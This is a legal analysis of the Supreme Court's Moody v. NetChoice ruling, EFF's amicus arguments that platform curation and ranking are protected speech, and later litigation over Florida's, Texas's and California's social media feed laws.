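# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument in Moody v. NetChoice that algorithmic curation is protected speech

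## What were the NetChoice cases about, and what did the Supreme Court decide?

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Florida law and a Texas law that limited how large social media companies may remove, rank and label what their users post. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, sued to block both laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, supported the challenge in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. On July 1, 2024, the justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether either law was constitutional. But a majority wrote that a platform can be speaking for itself when it curates a feed by choosing, ranking, labeling or removing other people's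 posts.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against the company, even if the deletion was unfair, but Facebook may have a claim against a state that orders it to restore the post. The two laws obscured this distinction by calling the platforms' decisions "censorship", and Texas told the Court that it was preventing "viewpoint discrimination". Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the Court uses that phrase for what governments may not do to private speakers. Texas was applying it to private speakers' decisions about which views to convey.

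### What the two laws required

Both states passed their laws in 2021. The Texas law, HB 20, applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly active users in the United States. It forbids them to "censor" a user or a post because of viewpoint. The law defines censoring to include banning, removing, demonetizing, "de-boosting" and denying "equal access or visibility", so the rule covers ranking as well as deletion. At oral argument, the Texas solicitor general explained neutrality by saying that a platform could take down every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not take down the posts in favor of the group and leave up the posts against it. The law makes exceptions, including for direct incitement to crime and otherwise unlawful speech. A platform that removes a post must also tell the user why and rule on any appeal within 14 business days.

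Florida's SB 7072 covers companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users worldwide, and it defines "social media platform" so loosely that search engines may qualify. The law gives certain speakers special treatment rather than imposing a general rule of viewpoint neutrality. A platform may not ban candidates for office or use its ranking to move posts by or about them up or down. It also may not delete, demote or label the work of a "journalistic enterprise" because of its content, and a business can qualify as one by publishing 100,000 words online and drawing 100,000 monthly users. For everyone else, the platform must apply its rules "in a consistent manner", change them no more than once every 30 days and let users opt out of algorithmic ranking in favor of a chronological feed. Each time it removes or alters a post, it must give the user a "thorough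 rationale" within seven days. Users can sue for up to $100,000 per violation, plus actual and punitive damages, whereas the Texas law allows only court orders requiring platforms to comply.

### Opposite answers from two appeals courts

Trial judges in both states blocked the laws before they could take full effect, and both states appealed.

In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld most of the Florida injunction. The court reasoned that a platform that removes or demotes a post makes a judgment "rooted in the platform's own views" about what is worth spreading. Florida had argued that platforms express nothing about most posts because they don't review them before they go up. EFF (2022) reported that the judges responded that the law was aimed at the posts platforms do remove or demote. The judges also found it too burdensome to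 make platforms explain millions of decisions a day, but they let Florida require platforms to publish their standards.

Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that content moderation is "not speech". It added that even if moderation were speech, Texas could regulate it in the interest of "protecting a diversity of ideas", and that the explanation rules required platforms only to "scale up" an appeals process they already had. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, a history of the Texas case, records that the judges likened platforms to conduits for transporting information rather than to newspapers. According to NetChoice, the Fifth Circuit lifted the Texas injunction in May 2022, the Supreme Court restored it the same month, and the Fifth Circuit lifted it again in September before putting its own ruling on hold. The two appeals courts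 now disagreed, and the Supreme Court took both cases.

### Why the Court sent both cases back

NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which are lawsuits to void a whole law rather than one application of it. Courts discourage them because a judge has to guess how a state will enforce a law it has not yet enforced. In most fields, the challenger has to show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. The standard is easier to meet in First Amendment cases, where a court will strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged against its "plainly legitimate sweep".

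Kagan set out the steps a court should follow. It first determines which companies and which of their services the law covers. It then decides which of those applications of the law violate the First Amendment. For the limits on moderation, it asks whether the state is intruding on editorial discretion, a publisher's freedom to decide what to carry and how to present it, for every covered platform and function. For the explanation rules, it asks whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression. Finally, it weighs the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones.

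The parties had argued as if the laws governed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the appeals courts had followed them. But the laws might also reach direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. The US Solicitor General, who argued on NetChoice's side, told the justices that her team had been asking "Does this even cover Gmail?" The Texas solicitor general did not know whether his state's law covered anything besides Facebook and YouTube. The laws' scope mattered because a rule that is unconstitutional for a curated feed could be valid for a messaging service, where the company makes few or no editorial choices, and enough valid applications would defeat a facial challenge. All nine justices agreed that the cases had to go back to the appeals courts, and the Court vacated both judgments, including the one NetChoice had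 won.

### Kagan on feeds and on "balance"

Kagan also addressed the Fifth Circuit's errors, writing that it would presumably repeat them if the Supreme Court said nothing. She drew on earlier cases about a newspaper, a utility's newsletter, cable operators and a parade for the rule that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. If the state orders a compiler to carry speech it would rather leave out, the state changes the compiler's own message. The rule protects only a party "engaged in its own expressive activity", which is why a shopping mall and a group of law schools had lost earlier cases over whom they must admit. A compiler that accepts nearly everything is still protected, because leaving out a few disfavored messages is also an editorial choice.

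Kagan then applied this reasoning to the Facebook and YouTube feeds. An algorithm selects a tiny fraction of the billions of available posts or videos to show each user. It relies mostly on the user's interests and past activity, but also on the platform's content standards, which set out the subjects or messages the platform bans or disfavors. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from the News Feed in one quarter of 2021, and YouTube deleted more than 6 million videos in a quarter. Under the Texas law, neither company could disfavor a post because it supports Nazi ideology, encourages teenage suicide or makes false claims of election fraud. Kagan concluded that when platforms use their standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order, "they are making expressive choices". She added that the Court had never made protection depend on the risk that someone would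 mistake a user's opinion for Facebook's.

Texas still had to justify its law. Kagan found that it failed a test that requires a substantial government interest "unrelated to the suppression of free expression". She did not decide whether to apply strict scrutiny, a harder test that requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means and is the most demanding in constitutional law. Texas openly wanted to correct what it saw as a skew against conservatives in the platforms' mix of posts, but Kagan held that a state may not override private speakers "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". She granted that the public needs access to a wide range of views, and that government may pursue this by other means, such as competition law. She also left room for regulating the platforms to serve other interests.

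The Court's reasoning depends on the platforms having content standards and using them. In footnote 5, the Court said it did "not deal here with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", meaning feeds that supply "the content they appear to want, without any regard to independent content standards". Kagan acknowledged that user behavior drives most of the ranking on Facebook and YouTube, but she still treated their main feeds as expressive because they also reflect judgments about acceptable speech.

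### The separate opinions

The footnote cites a concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full. Barrett wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice even if software does nearly all the deleting. But an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like "might be different". An artificial intelligence tool might also be different if its owners tell it to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what counts as hateful, because it is then unclear whether any person has chosen to reject a point of view. Barrett also asked whether a platform run from abroad has the same rights, since foreign companies located overseas have no First Amendment rights. She thought courts could answer such questions only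 one function at a time, and advised platforms to challenge the laws as applied to particular services.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the part of the opinion that draws the general rule from the older cases, but not the parts that apply it to Facebook and YouTube or reject Texas's interest. She agreed that the Eleventh Circuit had stated the precedents fairly and the Fifth had not. But she would not indicate how the cases should come out, because the records were so undeveloped. She thought courts had to look at how the regulated activity actually works, rather than rely only on a loose resemblance between a news feed and a newspaper.

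Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. He wrote that a compilation is protected when the compiler uses it to express some collective point, however abstract. The editors of a poetry anthology do this, unlike a neighbor who lists everyone's phone number. He doubted that anyone could yet conclude that the platforms meet this test, because they had refused to disclose how their algorithms work. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data every day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains. No person could review that much, and the engineers who build AI systems often cannot explain the systems' decisions. He asked whether such decisions are "equally expressive as the decisions made by humans."

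Alito's doubt is strongest where no person decided on a message beforehand. It is weaker where platforms remove posts under a written rule, since people wrote the rule, and Barrett's first example covers that case. Alito had a stronger point when he complained that the majority had skipped the states' argument about common carriage. Common carriers, such as railroads and telephone companies, must serve everyone, and the states said that the largest platforms now play that role. The two appeals courts had disagreed about this. Kagan did not address the question, and Thomas, writing separately, urged both courts to keep considering it. Thomas also argued that federal courts have no power to hear facial challenges, because the Constitution lets them decide only the dispute between the parties in front of them.

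### Binding law or side remark?

Lower courts must follow a court's holding, but not its dicta, the remarks it did not need to reach its result. Alito wrote that the only holding was NetChoice's failure to prove its facial challenge: "Everything else in the opinion of the Court is nonbinding dicta." Thomas agreed. Kagan's opinion gives them some support, since she wrote that the Court was vacating the judgments "for reasons separate from the First Amendment merits" and called the record incomplete even for the main feeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a summary for members of Congress, says the Court held that neither appeals court had analyzed the laws' full scope. Alito added that NetChoice might lose its facial challenge even if a court assumed that the Texas law was unconstitutional for the News Feed and the YouTube homepage. The Court's First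 Amendment discussion would then have had no effect on the outcome.

But a court cannot sort a law's applications into valid and invalid without knowing what counts as protected expression, and the Fifth Circuit had got that wrong. Kagan said she was addressing the error "to ensure that the facial analysis proceeds on the right path". She ordered proceedings "consistent with this opinion" and gave the Fifth Circuit two principles to follow: that presenting a curated compilation is itself speech, and that a state may not promote some views by burdening others. Five justices endorsed the whole opinion. Goldman (2024), a law professor who had filed his own brief in the cases, read it as protecting content moderation without settling whether either law would survive.

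The majority seems to have the stronger argument in the two NetChoice cases, since the lower courts can hardly treat its instructions on remand as side remarks. Alito's objection carries more weight in other cases. The rule about compilations comes from older holdings that bind courts anyway, but the majority applied it to social media on a preliminary record, and a judge with a fuller record or a case about a different kind of platform could distinguish that application.

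Judge Robert Hinkle, who has the Florida case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, treated the matter as settled. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that the Supreme Court had "made this clear", and he did not discuss whether the passage was dictum. Florida argued that platforms choose posts mainly by viewing habits, through algorithms with no human involvement. Hinkle accepted that the first point might be true ("Perhaps so") but rejected the second ("Not so"), because people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He found no genuine dispute that standards play a significant role at the six platforms before him. He read footnote 5 to exclude only feeds that ignore standards altogether, and concluded that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation". He considered Barrett's concern relevant later, when a court asks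 whether a regulation is justified, and wrote that a platform devoted mainly to keeping people engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation".

### Where the two cases stand

That order, dated June 18, 2026, sent the Florida case to trial. The plaintiffs had amended their complaint in November 2024 to add a claim they labeled as-applied, and Hinkle had refused to dismiss the suit in May 2025 (WUSF, *Judge rejects Florida's attempt to dismiss lawsuit about 2021 social media law*, 2025). Both sides then asked him to rule without a trial. He denied Florida's request because its whole defense was that the First Amendment does not apply. He denied the plaintiffs' request because the record still did not show how the law's valid and invalid applications compare. He held their new claim to the facial standard as well, because it asked for relief for a whole class of websites.

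Hinkle still harshly criticized parts of the law. He called the ban on ranking candidates' posts, as written, "literally impossible" to obey, since every post in a feed has to appear above or below another. He thought that ban and the consistency rule were probably too vague to stand, but preferred to try all the claims together. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blamed the Supreme Court for the law going to trial at all. Meanwhile, the parties are still following the injunction as the Eleventh Circuit narrowed it. It blocks the limits on moderation and the duty to explain each decision, but not the duties to publish standards, announce changes to them and disclose view counts. NetChoice lists the case as in progress.

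The Texas case has moved more slowly. In November 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Fifth Circuit returned it to the trial court to build a fuller record on how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers organize and remove content. The trial court must also consider whether the trade groups may sue on their members' behalf, and whether parts of the law could remain in force if others are struck down. In CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the plaintiffs argue that the court's task is narrower because *Moody* rejected Texas's case against editorial discretion and left open only whether HB 20 is invalid on its face. The suit was still pending on November 30, 2025. Goldman predicted in 2024 that both cases would return to the Supreme Court and that a final answer was probably years away.

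## What did EFF argue, and how much of it did the Court accept?

EFF argued that anyone who speaks by selecting and presenting other people's speech has a First Amendment right to do so without government direction, and that social media companies do this when they moderate and recommend posts. The Supreme Court accepted that argument for feeds like Facebook's and YouTube's. It left open whether the right covers other kinds of services, or feeds that rank posts only by user behavior. It did not adopt EFF's view that a duty to explain moderation decisions invades editorial privacy. Other groups made similar arguments to the Court, so the overlap does not show that EFF influenced the decision.

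EFF and five other nonprofit groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, National Coalition Against Censorship* on December 7, 2023. The four groups not named in the title were Authors Alliance, Fight for the Future, the First Amendment Coalition and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom. The six groups supported NetChoice and CCIA in both cases and asked the Court to strike down the provisions under review. But they wrote on behalf of internet users and called "inconsistent and opaque" moderation by private companies a problem.

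### The earlier briefs

EFF first took this position in November 2018, in a lawsuit that Prager University, a conservative media nonprofit, had brought against Google because YouTube tagged some of its videos as mature content. Prager argued that YouTube was a public forum and so had to obey the First Amendment as a government would. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2018), EFF told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that YouTube's treatment of Prager was "faulty on many accounts" but constitutional. EFF warned that if Prager won, YouTube would have to carry nearly everything the First Amendment protects, including non-obscene nudity and false statements that defame no one.

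The brief argued that the First Amendment does not restrict YouTube, because YouTube is not the government. It also argued, separately, that the First Amendment protects YouTube's own choices. EFF reported that the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2020 that YouTube is not a government actor. The second claim became more important when Texas and Florida passed their laws, because a company could win on the first and still have no right to defy a state law.

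EFF filed a brief in the Texas case, which it lists as *NetChoice v Paxton* (2021), on October 8, 2021, and another in the Fifth Circuit the following April. The later brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, National Coalition Against Censorship* (2022), differs from the 2023 Supreme Court brief in two ways. It relied partly on Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from most liability for what others post. EFF argued that Congress had passed the statute to encourage moderation, which Texas was trying to prevent. As *Review of Amicus Briefs Filed in NetChoice Cases Before the Supreme Court* (Miller, Lennett and colleagues, 2024) recounts, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear only two questions, both about the First Amendment, so that argument was outside the scope of the 2023 brief. EFF also changed its position on disclosure. In 2022 it accepted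 that transparency and complaint rules "may be appropriate" if legislators drafted them carefully, though it said Texas had not. In 2023 it argued that the duty to explain moderation decisions violates the First Amendment.

### Why users benefit from sites with different rules

EFF first argued that social media users benefit from being able to choose among sites with different rules. Its examples show that those rules often favor a viewpoint. Vegan Forum does not tolerate members who promote "contrary agendas". GodTube, a Christian video site, bans teachings that contradict the historic creeds. Rumble, a competitor to YouTube, prohibits videos that support Antifa or the Ku Klux Klan. Quora, which has 148 million monthly users in the United States, bans denial of the Holocaust and of the Armenian genocide. A rule of viewpoint neutrality would forbid such policies at any site large enough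 for the law to cover.

Many of the sites on EFF's list are far too small to meet the laws' size thresholds. EFF argued that almost every service hopes to grow and would have to plan for crossing them. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in only five years.

EFF also wanted the law to leave room for unmoderated sites, which could be valuable to dissidents. In 2018 it titled this part of its argument "In Praise of Unmoderated Platforms". By 2022 it had added the word "hypothetical", and in 2023 it conceded that no good large-scale example existed. The best-known unmoderated forum, 8kun, is full of hateful speech.

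The strongest opposition to this account of users' interests came from a group of academics and the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. In their *Brief of Law and History Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2024), John, Lawrence, Lessig and colleagues conceded that the Texas law would force platforms to keep Holocaust deniers, and said they would not support such a law in their own states. But they did not trust companies that profit from attention to moderate for the public's benefit, and they pointed to the rise in hate speech on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. EFF cited the same takeover as evidence that people recognize a site's editorial outlook, because users who had liked Twitter's old rules left and others arrived. Both observations can be true, but EFF's is more relevant to whether moderation is expression, since the First Amendment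 also protects editors who serve the public badly.

The Court did not decide whether users are better off under EFF's approach. Kagan's reasoning rests on the platforms' own right to speak. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who filed a brief with twenty colleagues, relied on the First Amendment right to receive information, which readers and listeners hold separately from the speaker. In *Scholars' Amicus Brief in the NetChoice Cases*, he described the laws as "compelled listening" that would force posts on people who did not want them. His argument would protect users even if platforms said nothing of their own. EFF's argument protects the company's right to speak, so users benefit only when the company's choices suit them.

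### The newspaper, the parade and the wedding website

EFF's main precedent was *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida had given any candidate whom a newspaper attacked the right to a free reply, printed as prominently as the attack. The law's defenders said that a few owners controlled the news and could manipulate public opinion. EFF stressed that the Court did not dispute this. The Court still struck down the law, because any remedy had to be "consensual" rather than governmental. A forced reply was unconstitutional even if it cost the newspaper nothing and displaced no other article.

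EFF then cited cases in which the Court had protected people who were not publishers in the usual sense. In *Hurley* (1995), the organizers of a Boston parade could exclude a message they did not want, even though they had admitted many other groups with little scrutiny. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a web designer could refuse to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. Those sites would have told the couples' own stories, so EFF described the designer as partly an intermediary for other people's speech, much like a social media company. EFF also compared platforms to a newspaper's opinion pages, which consist largely of letters, syndicated cartoons and articles by outsiders.

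EFF argued that Facebook's curation is protected speech even though Facebook publishes almost everything it receives, while a newspaper rejects most submissions. Selectivity, EFF wrote, "is not an on-off switch". Pennysavers, the local papers that print classified advertisements and public notices, have always taken nearly anything, and EFF saw no reason why they should have fewer rights than a paper with demanding editors.

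The Court accepted most of this, including the point about selectivity. In its analysis of the ruling, EFF matched that point to its own brief. Justice Kagan relied on *Tornillo* and *Hurley*, but not on the wedding website case.

### The shopping center

The scholars and the American Economic Liberties Project thought that *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) should control instead. In that case, the Court let California require a private mall to admit people who wanted to speak and collect signatures. John and colleagues argued that a social media site resembles the mall in every respect that mattered: its owner invites the public in, the state dictates no particular message, nobody attributes the visitors' views to the owner, and the owner can post a disclaimer. They contrasted this with a newspaper, which never opens its pages to everyone. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus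 Brief* also likened platforms to shopping center owners.

EFF distinguished *PruneYard* in a footnote, writing that the California rule had burdened the mall's expression only incidentally, while the Texas and Florida laws regulate a service that is itself expressive. The Court made nearly the same distinction, and it gave no weight to the scholars' point about whose views the public would think the posts expressed.

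John and other scholars asked NetChoice's side where the right to edit stops. A telephone company must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. The scholars imagined one that uses new technology to mute every call in which people advocate access to abortion. If choosing what to carry is enough to make a company an editor, they argued, the telephone company could claim the same right as Facebook, and any law against discrimination would be open to attack.

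EFF's emphasis on "inherently expressive" services suggests an answer, because people buy telephone service to reach each other, not to receive the company's selection of calls. But EFF did not explain how a court should identify an inherently expressive service, and the ruling did not settle that question. EFF later acknowledged that it is "less clear" how the right applies to messaging, online shopping and internet infrastructure.

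### Size and favored speakers

EFF argued that both laws are harder to justify because they apply only to large companies, though the laws' supporters treated size as a reason to regulate. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on publications that used more than $100,000 of ink and paper a year. EFF cited this case and a later one to argue that laws singling out speakers with large audiences must pass strict scrutiny. It added that Florida's definition of a social media platform seems to cover the *New York Times*, whose website averaged 145 million monthly visitors in 2022.

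EFF also attacked Florida's special treatment of candidates and large "journalistic enterprises". In EFF's view, this reinforced an advantage that politicians already had.

The Court did not reach either point, because it left the question of strict scrutiny open.

### The duty to explain

EFF objected to both states' explanation rules on the ground that editorial freedom includes privacy about how editors reach their decisions. It cited a 1972 appeals court ruling that overturned a contempt order against journalists who would not tell a grand jury who made editorial decisions and why. In another case, a judge blocked subpoenas for a consumer magazine's research methods. The Supreme Court refused in *Herbert v. Lando* to let publishers withhold such evidence when sued for a knowing or reckless falsehood, but it also said that a law opening the editorial process to inspection "merely to satisfy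 curiosity", or for some general public interest, would be unconstitutional.

EFF also objected on practical grounds. YouTube was already sending individual notices for about 9 million videos a quarter. The Texas law would extend notices and appeals to comments, and EFF, citing the legal scholar Daphne Keller, put the increase at more than 100-fold. EFF predicted that YouTube might avoid the cost by allowing fewer comments, ending moderation, or adopting cruder rules that made automatic notices easier to send but removed more legitimate speech.

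The practical objection is the stronger of the two. In the cases about editorial privacy, courts and investigators demanded a publisher's internal reasoning, while these laws ask a company to tell a user which rule a post broke. Companies can do this without revealing much, and EFF wants them to. It helped write the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code for content moderation. In 2018 EFF said the code called on companies to tell each affected user which policy they had applied, how they found the post and how to appeal. EFF answers that a state should not enforce such a code. A small service may be unable to comply, and EFF feared that Texas officials would use the duty to punish companies for their politics.

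The Court did not resolve this question. Before the ruling, it was unclear whether courts should apply strict scrutiny or the standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a lawyer-advertising case. *Zauderer* lets a government require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech unless they are unduly burdensome. Both appeals courts had used it, and EFF inferred from Kagan's instruction to ask about undue burdens that *Zauderer* applies. If EFF is right, the YouTube figures still help the platforms, but the editorial-privacy argument has less force than EFF wanted.

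### What EFF said about algorithms

EFF's brief contained little about algorithms, even though it defended some of the world's largest recommender systems, which predict what users will respond to and rank posts accordingly. EFF defined content moderation to include decisions about which posts to "publish, recommend, or amplify", and called a site's decision to recommend a post "inherently expressive". It objected that Florida would stop sites from using algorithms to arrange posts by or about candidates, even for users who preferred algorithmic recommendations. It did not ask whether the way a company computes a ranking affects the company's First Amendment rights.

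EFF came closest in discussing *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In that 2023 case, the Court rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided the terrorist group ISIS by hosting and recommending its posts. It described the companies' relationship to those posts as "passive", which seems at odds with calling them editors. EFF responded that the word described an arm's-length relationship with ISIS, whom the companies had treated like any other user. The Court was also working from the plaintiffs' allegations and asking whether the companies gave culpable help to terrorists. After *Moody*, EFF wrote that the Court had moved beyond treating moderation as passive. Kagan's description of how platforms remove, rank and label posts supports that reading. But *Taamneh* also concerned recommendations that the companies' software made from user behavior, and EFF's explanation does not establish that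 such a recommendation expresses anything.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, filed a brief on the same day in support of neither side, and it dealt with that problem directly. In EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), the group's lawyers asked the Court to separate three activities that NetChoice had grouped together:

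- **Hosting** is deciding which posts may exist on the site at all. EPIC agreed that a company which removes posts under its content policies resembles other private parties choosing whether to carry someone's speech. Laws that interfere with those removals should usually face heightened scrutiny, and parts of the Texas and Florida laws probably do interfere.
- **Ranking** is deciding which posts each user sees and in what order. Companies do some of this to enforce their policies, for instance by demoting hate speech. But the main ingredient is a record of behavior, from which the software estimates how people like this user responded to posts like this one. EPIC argued that such a system expresses nothing, because it has no regard for what the posts mean.
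- **Design** covers features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep people on the site whatever it is showing them.

EPIC compared NetChoice's position to a ruling that all walking is speech because marching in a parade is speech. It added that none of the precedents involved a law about the order in which someone presents material. *Tornillo* and *Hurley* were about being forced to carry material.

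EFF would presumably reply that order is part of presentation, as it is on a newspaper's front page, and that users come to a site for its selection. The Court agreed with EFF when a platform uses content standards to decide what appears and in what order. But in footnote 5 it left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and EPIC's argument is strongest for those feeds. The justices did not adopt EPIC's conclusion, but EFF's brief contains little that would help refute it. The two groups had less to disagree about in the cases before the Court, because the Texas law restricts removing or demoting content for its viewpoint, whatever method a company uses.

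### Why EFF defends the companies, and what it would let governments do

EFF has documented mistaken and unfair moderation for years. In its 2023 brief, it recounted that Facebook hid a post from Planned Parenthood of Michigan about the legal availability of abortion pills, and that Black users found TikTok suppressing their posts about Black Lives Matter. In 2022, EFF had described how Instagram removed posts about the Al-Aqsa mosque because a designated terrorist organization has "Al-Aqsa" in its name. EFF used these examples to dispute the states' premise that platforms are biased against conservatives in particular. EFF thinks moderation on the scale of these platforms will always produce errors, and that a government with power over moderation would add its own errors and favor its allies. "Users are far better off when publishers make editorial decisions free from government mandates,"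 David Greene, the lawyer who led the brief, said in an EFF statement.

That leaves users dependent on the companies unless something else limits their power. EFF proposed the voluntary Santa Clara Principles, along with laws that do not target editorial decisions, such as competition law, privacy legislation, and interoperability rules that let users move to a rival without losing contact with people they know. But it said legislatures must not adopt such rules to retaliate against editorial policies they dislike or to gain leverage over those policies.

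Of these, Kagan endorsed only competition law by name. She did not discuss interoperability or mention privacy law, though EFF argued on the day of the ruling that privacy law is also available.

EFF's opponents doubted that anyone can separate editorial regulation from other kinds so neatly. EPIC noted that NetChoice had already challenged a California privacy law partly because it affected how companies present information. A rule against using people's browsing history would change what a behavior-based feed shows them. John and colleagues made a similar point about competition law. The proposed American Innovation and Choice Online Act would bar large platforms from favoring their own products over rivals' where this materially harms competition, and a company could describe that preference as an editorial choice. EFF's test of targets and motives gives courts a reason to uphold many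 such laws, but it is harder to apply when a law's purpose is to change how a platform ranks things.

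## Can governments regulate AI-driven feeds after the ruling?

Governments can regulate AI-driven feeds for now, at least where a law limits how platforms use personal data to rank posts and leaves them free to enforce their own content standards. California may enforce restrictions on personalized feeds for minors, and most of the states that sued TikTok over its app in 2024 have defeated its attempts to end the cases early. But judges made nearly all of these rulings at a preliminary stage. The Ninth Circuit, the highest court to consider the California law, has not decided whether the feeds on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube are speech. EFF argued in that court that personalized feeds are speech.

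### How a feed ranks posts

Judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) draws largely on sworn declarations from Meta, TikTok and YouTube to describe how they build their feeds. Each system starts with a pool of posts it could show, and content standards limit that pool. Meta filters out "problematic items" such as sexual images, and TikTok excludes videos that break its rules from the pool for its "For You" feed. The companies may also demote or label a post instead of excluding it.

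The software then predicts how a particular user would respond to each remaining post. Meta's models use the user's past behavior and demographic information to estimate the probability that the user will like the post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. A formula combines these probabilities into one score for each post, which determines its place in the feed.

Engineers choose the software's data and set its objective. In *TikTok After Moody*, the Harvard law student Alexander Zhao divides the data into features of the video, such as its length or subject, and interaction history, such as who watched, liked or shared it. Training adjusts the software to do as well as possible on the objective. A YouTube executive told Davila that its software's objective is "long-term user satisfaction". Illinois alleges that TikTok's is engagement.

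A platform can rank posts using both predicted engagement and its content standards. Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.9 and post B has 0.5. If the platform ranks on engagement alone, A comes first. Now suppose A promotes extreme dieting, which the platform's standards disfavor, and the platform multiplies the score of every such post by 0.2. A's score falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and B comes first.

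The second ranking more clearly conveys a message from the platform, because someone at the company decided that posts like A deserve less attention and the penalty applies for every user. The first ranking is a forecast about one person, so another user might see B first even if no one at the company had changed their mind about either post.

In this example, the Texas law would forbid the 0.2 penalty if the platform based it on viewpoint. California's law does not restrict the penalty, but it stops the platform from using a minor's personal data to calculate the 0.9 and the 0.5 without a parent's consent.

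### California's law and the Ninth Circuit

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks media shared by users using information about the user or the user's device. A service needs verifiable parental consent to provide such a feed to someone it knows is a minor. From January 1, 2027, it must treat users as minors unless it has reasonably determined that they are adults. Minors can still search for posts and see posts from creators they follow. The law also sets default rules for minors' accounts, including one that limits personalized feeds to an hour a day unless a parent changes the limit.

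NetChoice sued, and Davila refused in 2024 to block the feed restrictions. He said NetChoice had to show that most or all of the feeds the law covers are expressive, and it had not. He saw "no apparent message" in a feed that recommends posts based only on the user's past activity. If a user concluded from such a feed that the platform thinks she likes a topic, he considered that her own interpretation.

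On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit left the feed restrictions in place. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, gave two reasons, and neither was that feeds are not speech:

- NetChoice could not challenge the restrictions as applied to its members, because a trade group may not sue for its members when the claim requires individual proof. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, and NetChoice had described only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in any detail.
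- Its facial challenge failed because it had not shown which services the law covers or how their algorithms work. Nelson wondered about ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb. He conceded that current doctrine may make the required showing unrealistic.

Nelson wrote that an algorithm that responds solely to users' behavior "probably is not expressive", while one that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be. But he said the court recognized only that some recommendation algorithms may be expressive and others not. He called artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own". EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) read the decision as confirming that *Moody* did not make all algorithmic feeds expressive. That is correct, but the decision also recognized that some may be.

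The rest of the opinion suggests that even if a court did find that the feeds are speech, California might be able to defend its feed restrictions under intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for laws that do not depend on content. Under that test, the judges upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default. They also rejected NetChoice's arguments that SB 976 as a whole is based on content. But they blocked a rule against showing minors how many likes a post has, because it singles out a particular message and fails strict scrutiny.

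### What EFF defended

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Freedom to Read Foundation*, EFF's lawyers Mackey and Armstrong (2025) defended the feeds, minors' use of them, and everyone's anonymity against age checks. They filed the brief jointly with two library groups in February 2025, seven months before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

EFF gave the least attention to the feeds. It called them "inherently expressive" because they reflect platforms' choices about organizing content, respond to what users do to spread their posts, and give people a manageable way to find speech. Only the first reason concerns the platform's own expression. EFF quoted Justice Kagan's statement that prioritizing content is the key to these services, but it did not discuss footnote 5, where she set aside feeds that respond solely to users' behavior.

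EFF's argument about users is more developed. Many people write and tag their posts so that a recommender system will pick them up, and EFF argued that minors who cannot use the system lose a way to find an audience. It compared the feeds to librarians who suggest books based on what a reader has enjoyed. Such suggestions can lead readers to books they wouldn't have known to look for. EFF said a law that stopped librarians from doing this for minors without a parent's consent would burden the young readers' rights, even if they could still search the shelves.

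Comparing recommendation software to librarians supports the reader's rights more strongly than the platform's. EFF says that librarians draw on their knowledge of the library's contents, whereas software may recommend a video regardless of its meaning.

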